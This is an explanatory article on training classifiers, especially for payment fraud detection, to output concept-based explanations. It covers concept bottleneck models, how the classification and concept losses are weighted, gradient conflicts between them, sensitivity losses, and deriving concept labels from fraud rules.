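# Training Classifiers to Explain Their Decisions in Concepts That Analysts Can Check

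## What is a concept-based explanation, and why train a classifier to give one?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a payment "fraudulent" or "legitimate", or assign a knee X-ray to a grade of arthritis. A concept-based explanation is a short list of concepts given with the decision. Each concept is a named property of the case that a domain expert recognises and can judge present or absent, such as "suspicious payment" or "bone spur". Developers can add such explanations to a finished classifier, or train the classifier from the start to output both the decision and the concepts. Much of the founding work on this second approach dates from 2018 to 2022. Most of it dealt with images, and researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, applied the idea to payments.

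Fraud detection is a good example of what an explanation is for, because people already check some of the model's output. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online merchant whose risk model gives every payment a score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves payments under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). A fraud analyst reviews the payments in between. She sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the device, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. If she approves a fraudulent payment, the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge. Rejecting an honest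 buyer may lose that buyer permanently, and escalating takes time. More recently, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) also describes a system that routes cases between automatic resolution and human review.

A score of 560 does not help the analyst much. It means the model is unsure, which she knew when the payment reached her queue, and it gives her no idea where to look.

### Feature scores and concepts

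The usual way to explain a classifier's decision is to list feature scores. A feature is one of the classifier's input variables, and its score estimates how far it pushed the output up or down. Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, give "MCC=7801" as an example of an entry. MCC stands for merchant category code, a number that card networks use to classify businesses. The analyst can confirm that the code is 7801, but the classifier took it from the payment record, so it was never in doubt. The score might be wrong, and the analyst can't check it against anything in the case file.

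Belém and colleagues contrast it with "suspicious payment". A concept like that, or "suspicious email", gives the analyst something to check. She can check whether the customer has tried several cards in the past week, or whether the email address looks like one a real person would use. If she finds nothing wrong with the address, the classifier has made a mistake about this payment, and she can trust its score less. Concepts can also count in a buyer's favour. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) give a list they drew up with fraud analysts, which includes "good customer history" and "all details match" as well as "suspicious device" and "high speed ordering".

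The drawback of such concepts is that they are vague. "Suspicious payment", for example, is a judgement that leaves open which fact prompted it. Balayan and colleagues partly dealt with this by arranging their concepts in a hierarchy, so that "suspicious billing shipping" covers narrower patterns such as "malformed addresses" and "malformed name". Some subjectivity remains, and two analysts may well disagree about the same email.

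Feature scores have not served analysts especially well either. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three popular tools on fraud analysts in *How can I choose an explainer?* and found that the analysts decided most accurately with no score and no explanation. The tools are still in use. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for detecting fraud in after-hours business deposits, computes feature scores with SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory that divides a prediction among the features. A language model then rewrites the scores in plain English for fraud officers. The wording is easier to understand, but each sentence still reports a feature score, so the officer is no better able to check it against the file.

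### How a classifier learns

The classifiers in question are mostly neural networks. A network passes the features through a series of layers, and each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to them. The weights are the network's parameters. At the end comes a raw score, which a sigmoid function squeezes into a probability between 0 and 1. (Where there are several mutually exclusive classes, a softmax function does the same job and makes the probabilities add up to 1.)

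Training requires past cases with known answers, or labels. It also requires a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction lies from its label. The standard choice is cross-entropy. Write y = 1 for a fraudulent payment and y = 0 for a legitimate one, and let p be the predicted probability of fraud. Then

loss = −[ y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

One of the two terms is always zero. For a fraudulent payment, the loss is −log(p), which is 0.11 if the classifier gave a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

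The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program computes the slopes by working backwards from the output layer, a procedure called backpropagation, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many batches of cases. With a sigmoid and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is p − y. A fraud (y = 1) given a probability of 0.1 therefore has a slope of −0.9, and the update raises its score.

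A network can learn concepts in the same way it learns decisions, because this training method works for any label. Several concepts can apply to one payment, so the developer gives each concept its own output and sigmoid, and supplies labels that record which concepts were present. Training then lowers a weighted sum of a classification loss, which penalizes wrong decisions, and an explanation loss, which penalizes poor explanations.

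### Explaining after training or during it

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that probes the finished classifier, without changing it, and builds an account of its behaviour. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on slight variations of the case being explained. Post-hoc methods are convenient because a company can keep using the model it already has. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) concede in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that there may be no alternative for a model that already exists.

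Using a second model to explain a classifier can produce misleading explanations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that the explanation model cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, one could discard the original and use the explanation model instead. An explanation model that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the two models give the same outputs, they may use different information to reach them. In Rudin's example of predicting re-arrest, age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions by using race even if the original model never did.

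Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* that when a post-hoc explanation looks wrong, it is hard to know whether the explanation method failed or the classifier relied on a spurious correlation. Suppose the explainer lists the buyer's browser version as the main reason for a high score, and the analyst is sure that browser versions have nothing to do with fraud. She should ignore the explanation and keep the score if the explainer is at fault, but distrust the score if the explanation is accurate and the classifier is at fault. She can't tell which is true from what is on her screen. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) still cites doubts about the robustness and fidelity of post-hoc explanations as the reason for building explanations into the model.

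When a separate explainer describes a classifier's decision, a wrong explanation could be the fault of either one. How far training the classifier to explain itself removes this ambiguity depends on how its decision is connected to the concepts. A concept bottleneck computes the decision only from the predicted concepts, so if it lists "suspicious email" when the address is fine, the classifier made that error and used it in the decision. But a developer can also compute the concepts and the decision side by side from the same hidden layer. Belém and colleagues warn that this parallel layout may produce decisions decoupled from their explanations, which would bring back the ambiguity. Sarkar and colleagues keep the prediction and the explanation separate to lose little accuracy, and add a loss term that penalises disagreement between them. The argument for training in the explanation is therefore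 strong for bottlenecks, but for other designs it depends on how closely the decision is tied to the concepts.

### Where the idea came from

Concepts can help explain a classifier even if they played no part in its training. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early and influential method of this kind, which uses concept activation vectors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the trained network, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets of internal activations at some layer. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped". She then tests whether a small step in that direction raises the zebra score for each zebra picture, and reports the share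 of pictures for which it does. Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and reject concepts whose results are inconsistent across runs.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola moved the explanation into training. In its basic form, their self-explaining neural network computes its output as a weighted sum of k concepts:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

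Here hᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present in case x, and θᵢ(x) is the concept's weight in that case. An extra penalty keeps the weights from changing sharply between similar cases. When no expert supplies the concepts, the network has to find them itself, and they come without names, which is a drawback for a fraud analyst. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, but a reader could work that out only by looking at sample digits.

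Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) at IBM Research got the concept names from people. Their framework, *TED* (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), is based on how a supervisor trains a new loan officer by going through applications and giving the right action and the reason for it. Each training case has features, a decision, and an explanation such as "insufficient salary". In the simplest version, each pair of decision and explanation becomes its own class ("reject, insufficient salary"), so any ordinary classification method can learn to predict both. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) developed more sophisticated versions in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* and tried them on chemical odours and skin cancer. Hind and colleagues acknowledged that the approach aims to replicate a human expert's reasoning and does not probe how the model reasons.

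Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the concept bottleneck to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. They revived the idea by resizing one layer of a network so that it had one unit per concept, and adding a loss that tied each unit to its concept. One part of the network, g, predicts concepts such as "bone spur" from an X-ray, x, and another part, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). A user can intervene by setting a predicted concept to a chosen value and recomputing the decision. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can switch that concept off and get a new grade. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*,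 still describe the same two parts. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on pictures and text together have since removed the need to annotate every image with its concepts.

Also in 2020, Balayan and colleagues applied this layout to online payments in a system called JOEL. Hidden layers feed a layer of fraud concepts, which feeds the decision. Analysts then mark the concepts on which they based their own decisions, and these marks become new training data. In *ConceptDistil*, Feedzai researchers Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) instead attach concepts to any existing classifier. They train one component to predict the concepts and another to imitate the classifier's output from them.

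### Three questions about one explanation

An analyst can ask whether the concepts in a concept-based explanation are true of the case, whether the decision follows from those concepts, and whether the decision is right. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering each one takes different evidence.

An analyst can check whether a concept is true by reading the case file, at least when the concept is clear enough for experts to agree on. Concept accuracy measures how well the predicted concepts match expert labels. The file doesn't show whether the decision follows from the concepts, because that is a fact about the model. Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) say in a University of Washington lecture, *Concept-based explanations*, that concepts "are not inherently explanations" and that explaining the model's predictions through them takes a further step. Whether the decision is right depends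 on who made the payment, which the merchant may learn only when a cardholder disputes the charge.

The answers can differ from one another in almost any combination. In the table, the bird example comes from Bogani and colleagues, and the payment examples are invented.

| Case | Concept true? | Decision follows from it? | Decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bottleneck fails to detect a bird's striped chest and outputs the wrong species | No | Yes | No |
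| The buyer is travelling, so "suspicious IP" is a fair description, and the classifier rejects an honest payment because of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Suspicious email" is wrong, the classifier rejects the payment because of it, and the payment happens to be fraudulent | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Suspicious email" is correct and the payment is fraudulent, but the classifier rejected it for its delivery country | Yes | No | Yes |

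The payment rejected for its delivery country is the difficult case, because everything the analyst can check looks right. She will wrongly conclude that the email address drove the score, and she may rely on that conclusion when an honest customer later orders from the same country.

In principle, a bottleneck rules this case out, since the decision has no input except the concepts. But a unit labeled "suspicious email" does not necessarily respond to what an analyst means by those words. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that explaining decisions with concepts does not show that the network uses their meaning. Margeloiu (2021) reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that the concepts in bottleneck models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

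A decision "follows from" concepts only within the model. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes the model's predicted concept without changing the world. For example, swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck can use swelling as evidence, and correcting the predicted swelling can improve the predicted grade, even though inducing swelling in a patient's knee would not give her arthritis.

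## How is the explanation loss combined with the classification loss?

Belém and colleagues write the weighted sum of the two losses as follows:

L = α · L_D + (1 − α) · L_E

Here L_D is the classification loss and L_E is the explanation loss. The loss weight, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses before training. Training uses only the decision labels when α = 1 and only the concept labels when α = 0.

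The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy. The simplest explanation loss is a concept loss, which applies binary cross-entropy (cross-entropy for a yes-or-no label) to each concept separately. Write sⱼ = 1 if concept j is present in the case and 0 if it is absent, and let cⱼ be the predicted probability that it is present. Then

L_E = −Σⱼ [ sⱼ · log(cⱼ) + (1 − sⱼ) · log(1 − cⱼ) ]

The log(cⱼ) term penalises the network for missing a concept that is there, and the log(1 − cⱼ) term for reporting one that isn't.

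In their description of JOEL, Balayan and colleagues print the concept loss without the term for absent concepts. The same form works for the decision loss because softmax lowers the probabilities of the other classes when it raises that of the right one. The concepts use separate sigmoids, so raising the probability of one does not change the others. Under the printed formula, an absent concept therefore adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network predicts for it. The network could bring the loss almost to zero by predicting that every concept is present, and the analyst would see both "suspicious email" and "good customer history" on every payment.

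This may only be a misprint. We can't tell from the published results, because Balayan and colleagues measure concept accuracy by AUC, the probability that a payment with the concept scores higher than a payment without it. AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it could be high even if every score were close to 1.

### One payment, worked through

Suppose a fraudulent payment has three concepts, and the decision layer computes its raw score as a weighted sum of the predicted concepts plus a bias of −1.

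| Concept | Label | Predicted | Decision weight | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.223 |
| Suspicious payment | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.916 |
| Good customer history | 0 | 0.3 | −2 | 0.357 |

The raw score is 2 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.6, and the sigmoid turns it into a fraud probability of 0.646. Since the payment is fraudulent, L_D = −log(0.646) = 0.437. The three concept losses add up to L_E = 1.496, most of which comes from the missed "suspicious payment". With α = 0.5, the total loss is 0.967.

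If the developer averages the concept losses instead of adding them, L_E falls to 0.499, and the concepts count for a third as much at the same α. Adding over k concepts with loss weight α gives the same balance as averaging with a loss weight of α / (α + (1 − α)k). A weight of 0.5 when adding is therefore equivalent to a weight of 0.25 when averaging over three concepts, and to less than 0.01 when averaging over 112.

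*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the losses over concepts, while *TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, averages them. Papers also differ in which loss they weight. Koh and colleagues leave the classification loss unweighted and multiply the concept losses by λ, which equals (1 − α)/α. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, multiply only the classification loss and call that weight α. In their notation, α = 1 gives the two losses equal weight, whereas in Belém and colleagues' notation it gives the concept losses no weight.

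Published weights are therefore hard to compare. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for knee X-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds, but they add the losses over 10 concepts for knees and 112 for birds, so the weights on the average concept loss are 10 and 1.12. These weights are still only roughly comparable, because the knee model uses squared error and the bird model uses cross-entropy. *SL-CBM* (2026) gives its concept loss a weight of 10,000 against 1 for the decision, but that figure alone is a poor measure of how much the concepts matter in training.

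When concepts are rare, a network can get a low concept loss by mostly predicting "absent". Koh and colleagues weight each concept's cross-entropy to correct for this, because concepts in their bird data are absent about nine times as often as they are present. *DF-CBM* (2026), a deepfake detector, multiplies the loss on present labels by the ratio of absent to present labels. It also gives less weight to the loss on absent labels for fake images, where those labels are less reliable.

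This kind of weighting changes what the score means. If a concept is present in one case out of ten, a network that can't tell the cases apart does best by always predicting 0.1. With a ninefold weight on present labels, it does best by always predicting 0.5. An analyst who reads 0.5 as an even chance would be badly wrong unless the developer recalibrates the scores.

### Where the two losses pull apart

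In a concept bottleneck, both losses change the concept scores. Let aⱼ be the raw score of concept j, so that cⱼ = sigmoid(aⱼ). The slope of the concept loss with respect to aⱼ is

cⱼ − sⱼ

This is the same result as p − y for the decision. The classification loss reaches the concept through a chain of three steps. A small rise in aⱼ raises cⱼ at the rate cⱼ(1 − cⱼ), a rise in cⱼ changes the raw decision score at the rate wⱼ (the decision weight), and a rise in that score changes the loss at the rate p − y. Multiplying them gives

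(p − y) · wⱼ · cⱼ(1 − cⱼ)

Training multiplies the two slopes by 1 − α and α, respectively, then adds them. (Balayan and colleagues give them equal weight.) A negative slope means the next update raises the concept's score. The slopes for the payment above are as follows.

| Concept | Slope from concept loss | Slope from classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email (label 1) | −0.2 | −0.11 |
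| Suspicious payment (label 1) | −0.6 | −0.13 |
| Good customer history (label 0) | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| Good customer history, if its label were 1 | −0.7 | +0.15 |

With the original labels, both losses push each concept's score in the same direction. For "suspicious payment", both raise the score because the concept is present and reporting it also makes the fraud easier to catch.

Now suppose the customer does have a good history, perhaps because a thief has taken over an old account. The label for "good customer history" becomes 1, and the concept loss pushes its score up with a slope of −0.7. The classification loss still pushes the score down, because a good history is evidence against fraud and the payment is fraudulent. The easiest way to improve this decision therefore includes lowering the score for a concept that is true of the customer.

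The loss weight α determines whether the classification loss or the explanation loss has more effect on the score for good history. If the developer adds the concept losses, the score rises as long as α is below about 0.82. If she averages them, the limit drops to about 0.61. Above the limit, training on this payment lowers the score, even though the expert marked the concept as present.

The classifier can also improve the decision honestly, by changing the decision weight for good history. The slope for that weight is (p − y) · cⱼ, about −0.11 here, so the update moves the weight from −2 towards zero and good history becomes weaker evidence of an honest payment. Joint training makes both changes at once, and the classification loss does not favour the honest one.

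Every slope from the classification loss contains the factor p − y, so this loss has almost no effect on the concepts once the classifier is confidently right. Its effect is strongest on payments where the concepts lead to the wrong decision. If the two losses keep conflicting over "good customer history" on fraudulent payments, the list may lack a concept for stolen accounts, and adding one could help more than changing α.

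The factor cⱼ(1 − cⱼ) is at most 0.25, and it shrinks towards zero as cⱼ approaches 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues' main bird models avoid it by passing raw concept scores to the decision layer. When they passed probabilities instead in one experiment, the joint model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, though interventions worked better. They suspected that the sigmoid made training harder, and the extra factor in the slope is consistent with that.

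### Three ways to connect the concepts to the decision

All these slopes are for a concept bottleneck, which predicts the concepts first and then uses them to predict the decision. Developers also use a parallel design, which predicts the concepts and the decision side by side, and a side branch, where a separate explanation component takes the classifier's features or hidden layers as input. The formula for the summed loss can be the same in all three designs, but the gradients pass through different parts of the model.

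| Wiring | What the classification loss trains | What an intervention changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chained | The decision layer, the concept layer and everything before them | The classifier's decision |
| Parallel | The decision output and the shared layers | Nothing beyond the concept itself |
| Side branch | The classifier | The decision implied by the branch |

In the parallel wiring, the classification loss has zero gradient with respect to a concept's raw score. Both losses still affect the earlier shared layers, where they may push the network to represent different patterns. The network can reduce both losses by storing the evidence for "suspicious email" in one part of the hidden layer and basing the decision on another part. This can cause the decoupling that Belém and colleagues warn about.

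The side branch isolates the classifier further. Feedzai's ConceptDistil leaves the existing classifier unchanged, so the explanation loss cannot damage or improve its decisions. Such designs need an agreement loss to keep the explanation consistent with the classifier's output.

Koh and colleagues also discuss a mixture as a remedy for an incomplete list of concepts. In this design, the decision layer receives the concepts and has a direct connection to the input. That connection can supply what the list leaves out, but it may also carry information about the listed concepts. If a radiologist switches off "bone spur", the bone spur may still affect the grade through the direct connection.

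Balayan and colleagues compared the chained and parallel wirings on online payments, training 71 models of each. They scored decisions by fraud recall at a 3% false positive rate, which is the share of frauds that a model catches when it wrongly flags 3% of honest payments. The best chained model reached 22.81%. Only one parallel model made the top 15, in twelfth place with 19.95%, though some parallel models predicted the concepts better. The best model's score is somewhat inflated because they selected it on the same test set that produced these figures, and they don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs. Still, selecting one lucky model can't explain why chained models took all the other places in the top 15.

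Koh and colleagues got a different result with images. Their parallel models misclassified 16.2% of birds and their best chained models 19.9%, while the two were about equal on knee images. The payments result may differ because its concept labels came from fraud rules and so were already informative about fraud. Balayan and colleagues expected the chained wiring to help when the concepts are closely related to the decision. Neither experiment shows that one wiring is generally more accurate, so the better reason to choose the chained one is that the analyst can correct a concept and get a new decision.

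### Three orders of training

A developer who has chosen the chained wiring can train the two parts together or one at a time. Koh and colleagues compared three orders:

- **Independent.** The concept predictor learns from the concept labels. Separately, the decision layer learns to predict the decision from the true concept labels. The developer joins the two parts only when training is over.
- **Sequential.** The concept predictor learns first, in the same way. The decision layer then learns from the predicted concepts.
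- **Joint.** Both parts learn at the same time from the weighted sum of losses.

Only joint training lets the classification loss change the concept predictor. In the other two orders, that loss can change only the decision weights, so the conflict over "good customer history" cannot arise. According to Koh and colleagues, joint training becomes ordinary training without concepts as the weight on the concept loss approaches zero, and it approaches sequential training as that weight grows without limit.

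In independent training, the decision layer learns from the true concepts but receives predicted ones in use. For the payment above with its original labels, it would receive the true concepts (1, 1, 0) in training and, with the same weights, give a fraud probability of 0.92. In use, it would receive the predictions (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) and give 0.65. Sequential training avoids this mismatch because the decision layer learns from the predictions, so it can put less weight on a concept that the network often gets wrong.

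| Order | Knee grade error (0–3 scale) | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |

The knee errors in Koh and colleagues' results are root mean square errors. Most of the differences are within the spread between repeated runs. The clear exception is the bird species error, which joint training cut by about four percentage points. Joint training did not make the bird concepts less accurate on average, so any conflict between the losses does not show up in that measure.

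The ranking changes once people correct the concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted knee concepts with the true values, the independent model had the lowest error, as expected, since its decision layer was trained on true values. With a low concept weight (λ = 0.01 on the knee data), the joint model's error rose slightly after the same correction, because its decision layer had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after. For a fraud team whose analysts will correct concepts, how a model responds to corrections matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

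Later work mostly agrees on the trade-off. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse. The bird results give little support for the claim about performance. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, the independent and sequential models performed equally well, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 70.38% for independent and 69.87% for sequential training on the same dataset. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which covers detecting defects in images of manufactured goods, joint training did about as well as independent training and was slightly better at telling defective images from normal ones.

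Joint training can also raise accuracy through leakage, where the predicted concepts carry extra information about the class. Margeloiu found that a joint model far outperformed a decision layer given the true concepts, which suggests leakage.

Some developers mix the training orders. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, a 2022 paper on attacks against such models, describes a hybrid that trains the concepts alone before adding the classification loss, so that the network already has usable concepts when the two losses start to conflict. *TRACE* instead starts by training everything jointly, then freezes the image-processing layers at epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) so that the concepts stop shifting while the later layers finish learning.

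### Choosing the loss weight

The right α depends on how much accuracy a business would give up for better explanations, so no formula gives it in advance. Most developers train many models and compare them. Belém and colleagues varied α along with the number and size of the hidden layers and the learning rate (the size of each training step). They then kept the models that no other model beat on both fraud recall and concept accuracy. Some of the discarded models predicted concepts relatively well but caught very little fraud. These models weighted the explanation heavily but also had a low learning rate, so the weight may not be the only cause.

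Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most accurate decisions while keeping concept accuracy high. Their interventions on the knee task failed at λ = 0.01, which suggests also checking whether correcting some concepts on held-out cases improves the decisions.

More recent searches find that a broad middle range of weights works. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) tests the MixCEM model and recommends a concept weight between 1 and 2.5, which corresponds to α between about 0.29 and 0.5. Higher weights made the decisions less accurate, and lower ones made the concepts less accurate. MixCEM unexpectedly still responded well to interventions when trained without a concept loss. Its developers think this is because another term in its loss trains the decision layer as if someone had already corrected every concept.

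The two losses don't always compete. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), training with both losses consistently produced better decisions than training with the classification loss alone.

Searching over several loss weights quickly takes a lot of computation. *SL-CBM* tried eight weights for one extra loss term and two for another, and reports that settings tuned on a small dataset also worked on the full one. For a payments company with millions of transactions, tuning on a small sample could avoid most of the computation, provided that the sample contains enough fraud.

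An alternative is to let the training program adjust the weight. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this by keeping a running mean of each loss and multiplying the concept loss by

λ · (mean classification loss) / (mean concept loss)

With λ = 1, this method brings the two losses to about the same size. If the means were those of the example payment, the multiplier would be 0.437 / 1.496, or 0.29. If the developer averaged over concepts instead of adding, the multiplier would be 0.88, but its product with the explanation loss would be the same, so the choice between adding and averaging no longer matters. A possible drawback follows from the formula. As the decisions improve, the mean classification loss shrinks, which reduces the concept weight. A network that gets nearly every training decision right could therefore have little pressure to fix its remaining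 concept errors.

### Methods for conflicting gradients

Rescaling the losses changes the size of their gradients, but the gradients may still point in opposing directions. Researchers usually measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) counts any negative cosine as a conflict. *PiKE* (2025) instead compares each task's gradient with the gradient of the total loss. A conflict in this sense means that the next step may worsen performance on that task.

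With the original labels, the cosine between the gradients of the two losses is 0.91 across the example payment's three concept scores. If the label for "good customer history" is changed to 1, the cosine falls to −0.02. This value barely indicates a conflict, because the agreement on the other two concepts almost cancels the disagreement on this one. This is a small-scale example; real methods compare gradients over all the shared parameters and a batch of cases.

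*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) reviews the standard remedies. GradNorm adjusts the sizes of the gradients so that the tasks learn at similar rates. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other, then adds what is left. CAGrad chooses a step that improves the average loss while limiting the harm to the worst-performing task. On the example payment, PCGrad would change almost nothing because the gradients are already nearly at right angles, and the classification loss would keep pulling "good customer history" down. These methods protect the concept loss as a whole, so predictions of a single concept that conflicts with classification can still get worse.

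PCGrad also favours the loss with the larger gradient. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) finds that, for two losses, this bias grows with the square of the ratio between the gradients' lengths. With the changed label, the concept gradient of the example payment is about four times as long as the classification gradient, so a small PCGrad step would reduce the concept loss about 17 times as much as the classification loss. Rescaling the two remainders to equal length before adding them lowers that ratio to about four, and gives the same direction as the ConFIG method. A developer who uses PCGrad therefore still has to think about α and whether to add or average the concept losses.

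How often gradients conflict depends on the task. *TRINITY* (2026) tracks three losses in a system that picks out video highlights. The cosines between their gradients were negative early in training and then settled near zero, and a method for aligning the gradients made little difference. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) likewise finds that its improved version of ConFIG helps most in an early, high-conflict phase. *PiKE* reports that conflicts are common in image models and small language models but rare when training large language models. None of these experiments involved concepts. Fraud networks such as JOEL are small, with 128 units in their widest hidden layer, so the result for large language models may not apply to them. If conflict occurs mainly at the start, training the concepts first, as the hybrid order does, may be a simpler remedy.

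*GTA* (2025), a method for training text classifiers on two losses, handles conflict more bluntly by keeping only one of the losses when the cosine is negative. That would be risky for concept explanations. If a developer dropped the concept loss whenever it conflicted with the classification loss, the network would get no concept training on cases like the stolen account, where the true concepts point away from the right decision. Analysts most need the concepts to be true for those payments.

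### Penalising sensitivity instead of wrong concepts

A developer can also penalise a classifier when its decision depends on a concept. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) does this by building a training loss from the concept activation vector.

They start with a trained classifier and the vector for a concept such as "red" in one of its layers. They then compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to that layer's activations. If this gradient runs along the concept's direction, a little more or less red would change the loss considerably. If the two are at right angles, a small change in redness makes no difference. Their sensitivity loss is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

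L_C = | cos(gradient of the loss, concept direction) |

They add λ · L_C to the classifier's original loss and train for a few more epochs. Taking the absolute value stops training from overshooting zero and creating the opposite bias. To make a classifier depend more on a concept, they replace L_C with 1 − L_C.

This method needs no concept outputs, no change to the network's structure and no concept labels on the training cases. A set of 50 to 150 example images is enough to define a concept. But the classifier may represent the concept inaccurately. If every red image in the training data shows a zero, the network's direction for "red" partly represents "zero". Gupta and colleagues therefore take the direction from DINO, a large image model trained on far more varied pictures, and map it into the smaller network's layer. They also replace the final loss in the formula with the distance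 between a case's activations and typical activations for its class, so that they can apply the method to an intermediate layer.

They tested the method on handwritten digits where each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were reversed in the test. The original classifier had learned the colours and scored 0.1%. The sensitivity loss raised this to 26.97% with the classifier's own concept directions and to 41.83% with DINO's. They also trained a gender classifier on photographs of faces where the women were young and the men old. Reducing its sensitivity to age raised its accuracy on the reversed test set from 56.87% to 63%.

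Gupta and colleagues also report that the share of images on which the age concept pushed the output up fell from 0.78 to 0.13. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the training loss targets almost the same quantity. The accuracy of 41.83% on handwritten digits is still poor, so the network presumably kept using colour to some extent.

A sensitivity loss would suit a fraud team whose classifier has a known bias, such as rejecting payments because of their delivery country. The team could collect examples that define the bias and train the classifier to rely on it less, although Gupta and colleagues worked only with images. The method produces no concepts for an individual payment, so the analyst would see no new information on her screen. The loss could also be misused, since Gupta and colleagues point out that it can strengthen a bias as easily as weaken one.

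## Where do the concept labels come from?

A payments company already records whether each payment turned out to be fraudulent, so it may have millions of decision labels without having asked anyone for them. It rarely has concept labels, such as whether the email address looked suspicious. Belém and colleagues explain that many systems have nowhere to enter such a judgement, and that companies which do keep their analysts' reasons tend to keep them in an unstructured form that software can't easily process. Paying experts to label old payments is slow and expensive, especially as they have to consider every concept on the list for each payment.

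The early work on fraud therefore relied mostly on weak labels and used a small number of expert labels to check or correct them.

### Turning fraud rules into labels

Many merchants with a fraud model also run an older system of hand-written rules. In the pipeline that Balayan and colleagues describe, each payment passes through the rules before the classifier scores it. A rule might check for an abnormal amount, or for an IP address on a blacklist. Its description is in plain language and often points to a concept, so the JOEL team matched the rules with the concepts on their list. Fraud specialists supervised the matching, which produced 300 associations. Two of the rules were:

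| Rule | Concepts it maps to |
|---|---|
| The order includes product styles classed as risky | Suspicious items |
| The buyer has tried a set number of cards in the past week | Suspicious customer, suspicious payment |

A payment that triggers both rules gets all three labels. A program can label any number of past payments this way. Balayan and colleagues labeled 9.3 million from an online retailer, about 2% of which were fraudulent. This technique is called distant supervision because the labels come from a source built for another purpose.

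Labels made this way have some predictable faults. When no rule fires, the payment gets the label "absent", even if that is only because nobody wrote a rule for that kind of oddity. Two concepts that share a rule will often have the same label, which makes it hard for a network to learn the difference between them. People write fraud rules to catch fraud, so very few map to "good customer history" or "all details match". "Suspicious delivery" had only five rules, all of which fired rarely.

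The comparison between chained and parallel wirings also used these labels, so the parallel models that scored higher on concept prediction were only better at predicting which rules had fired. Balayan and colleagues chose their final model by fraud recall and used concept accuracy only to break ties.

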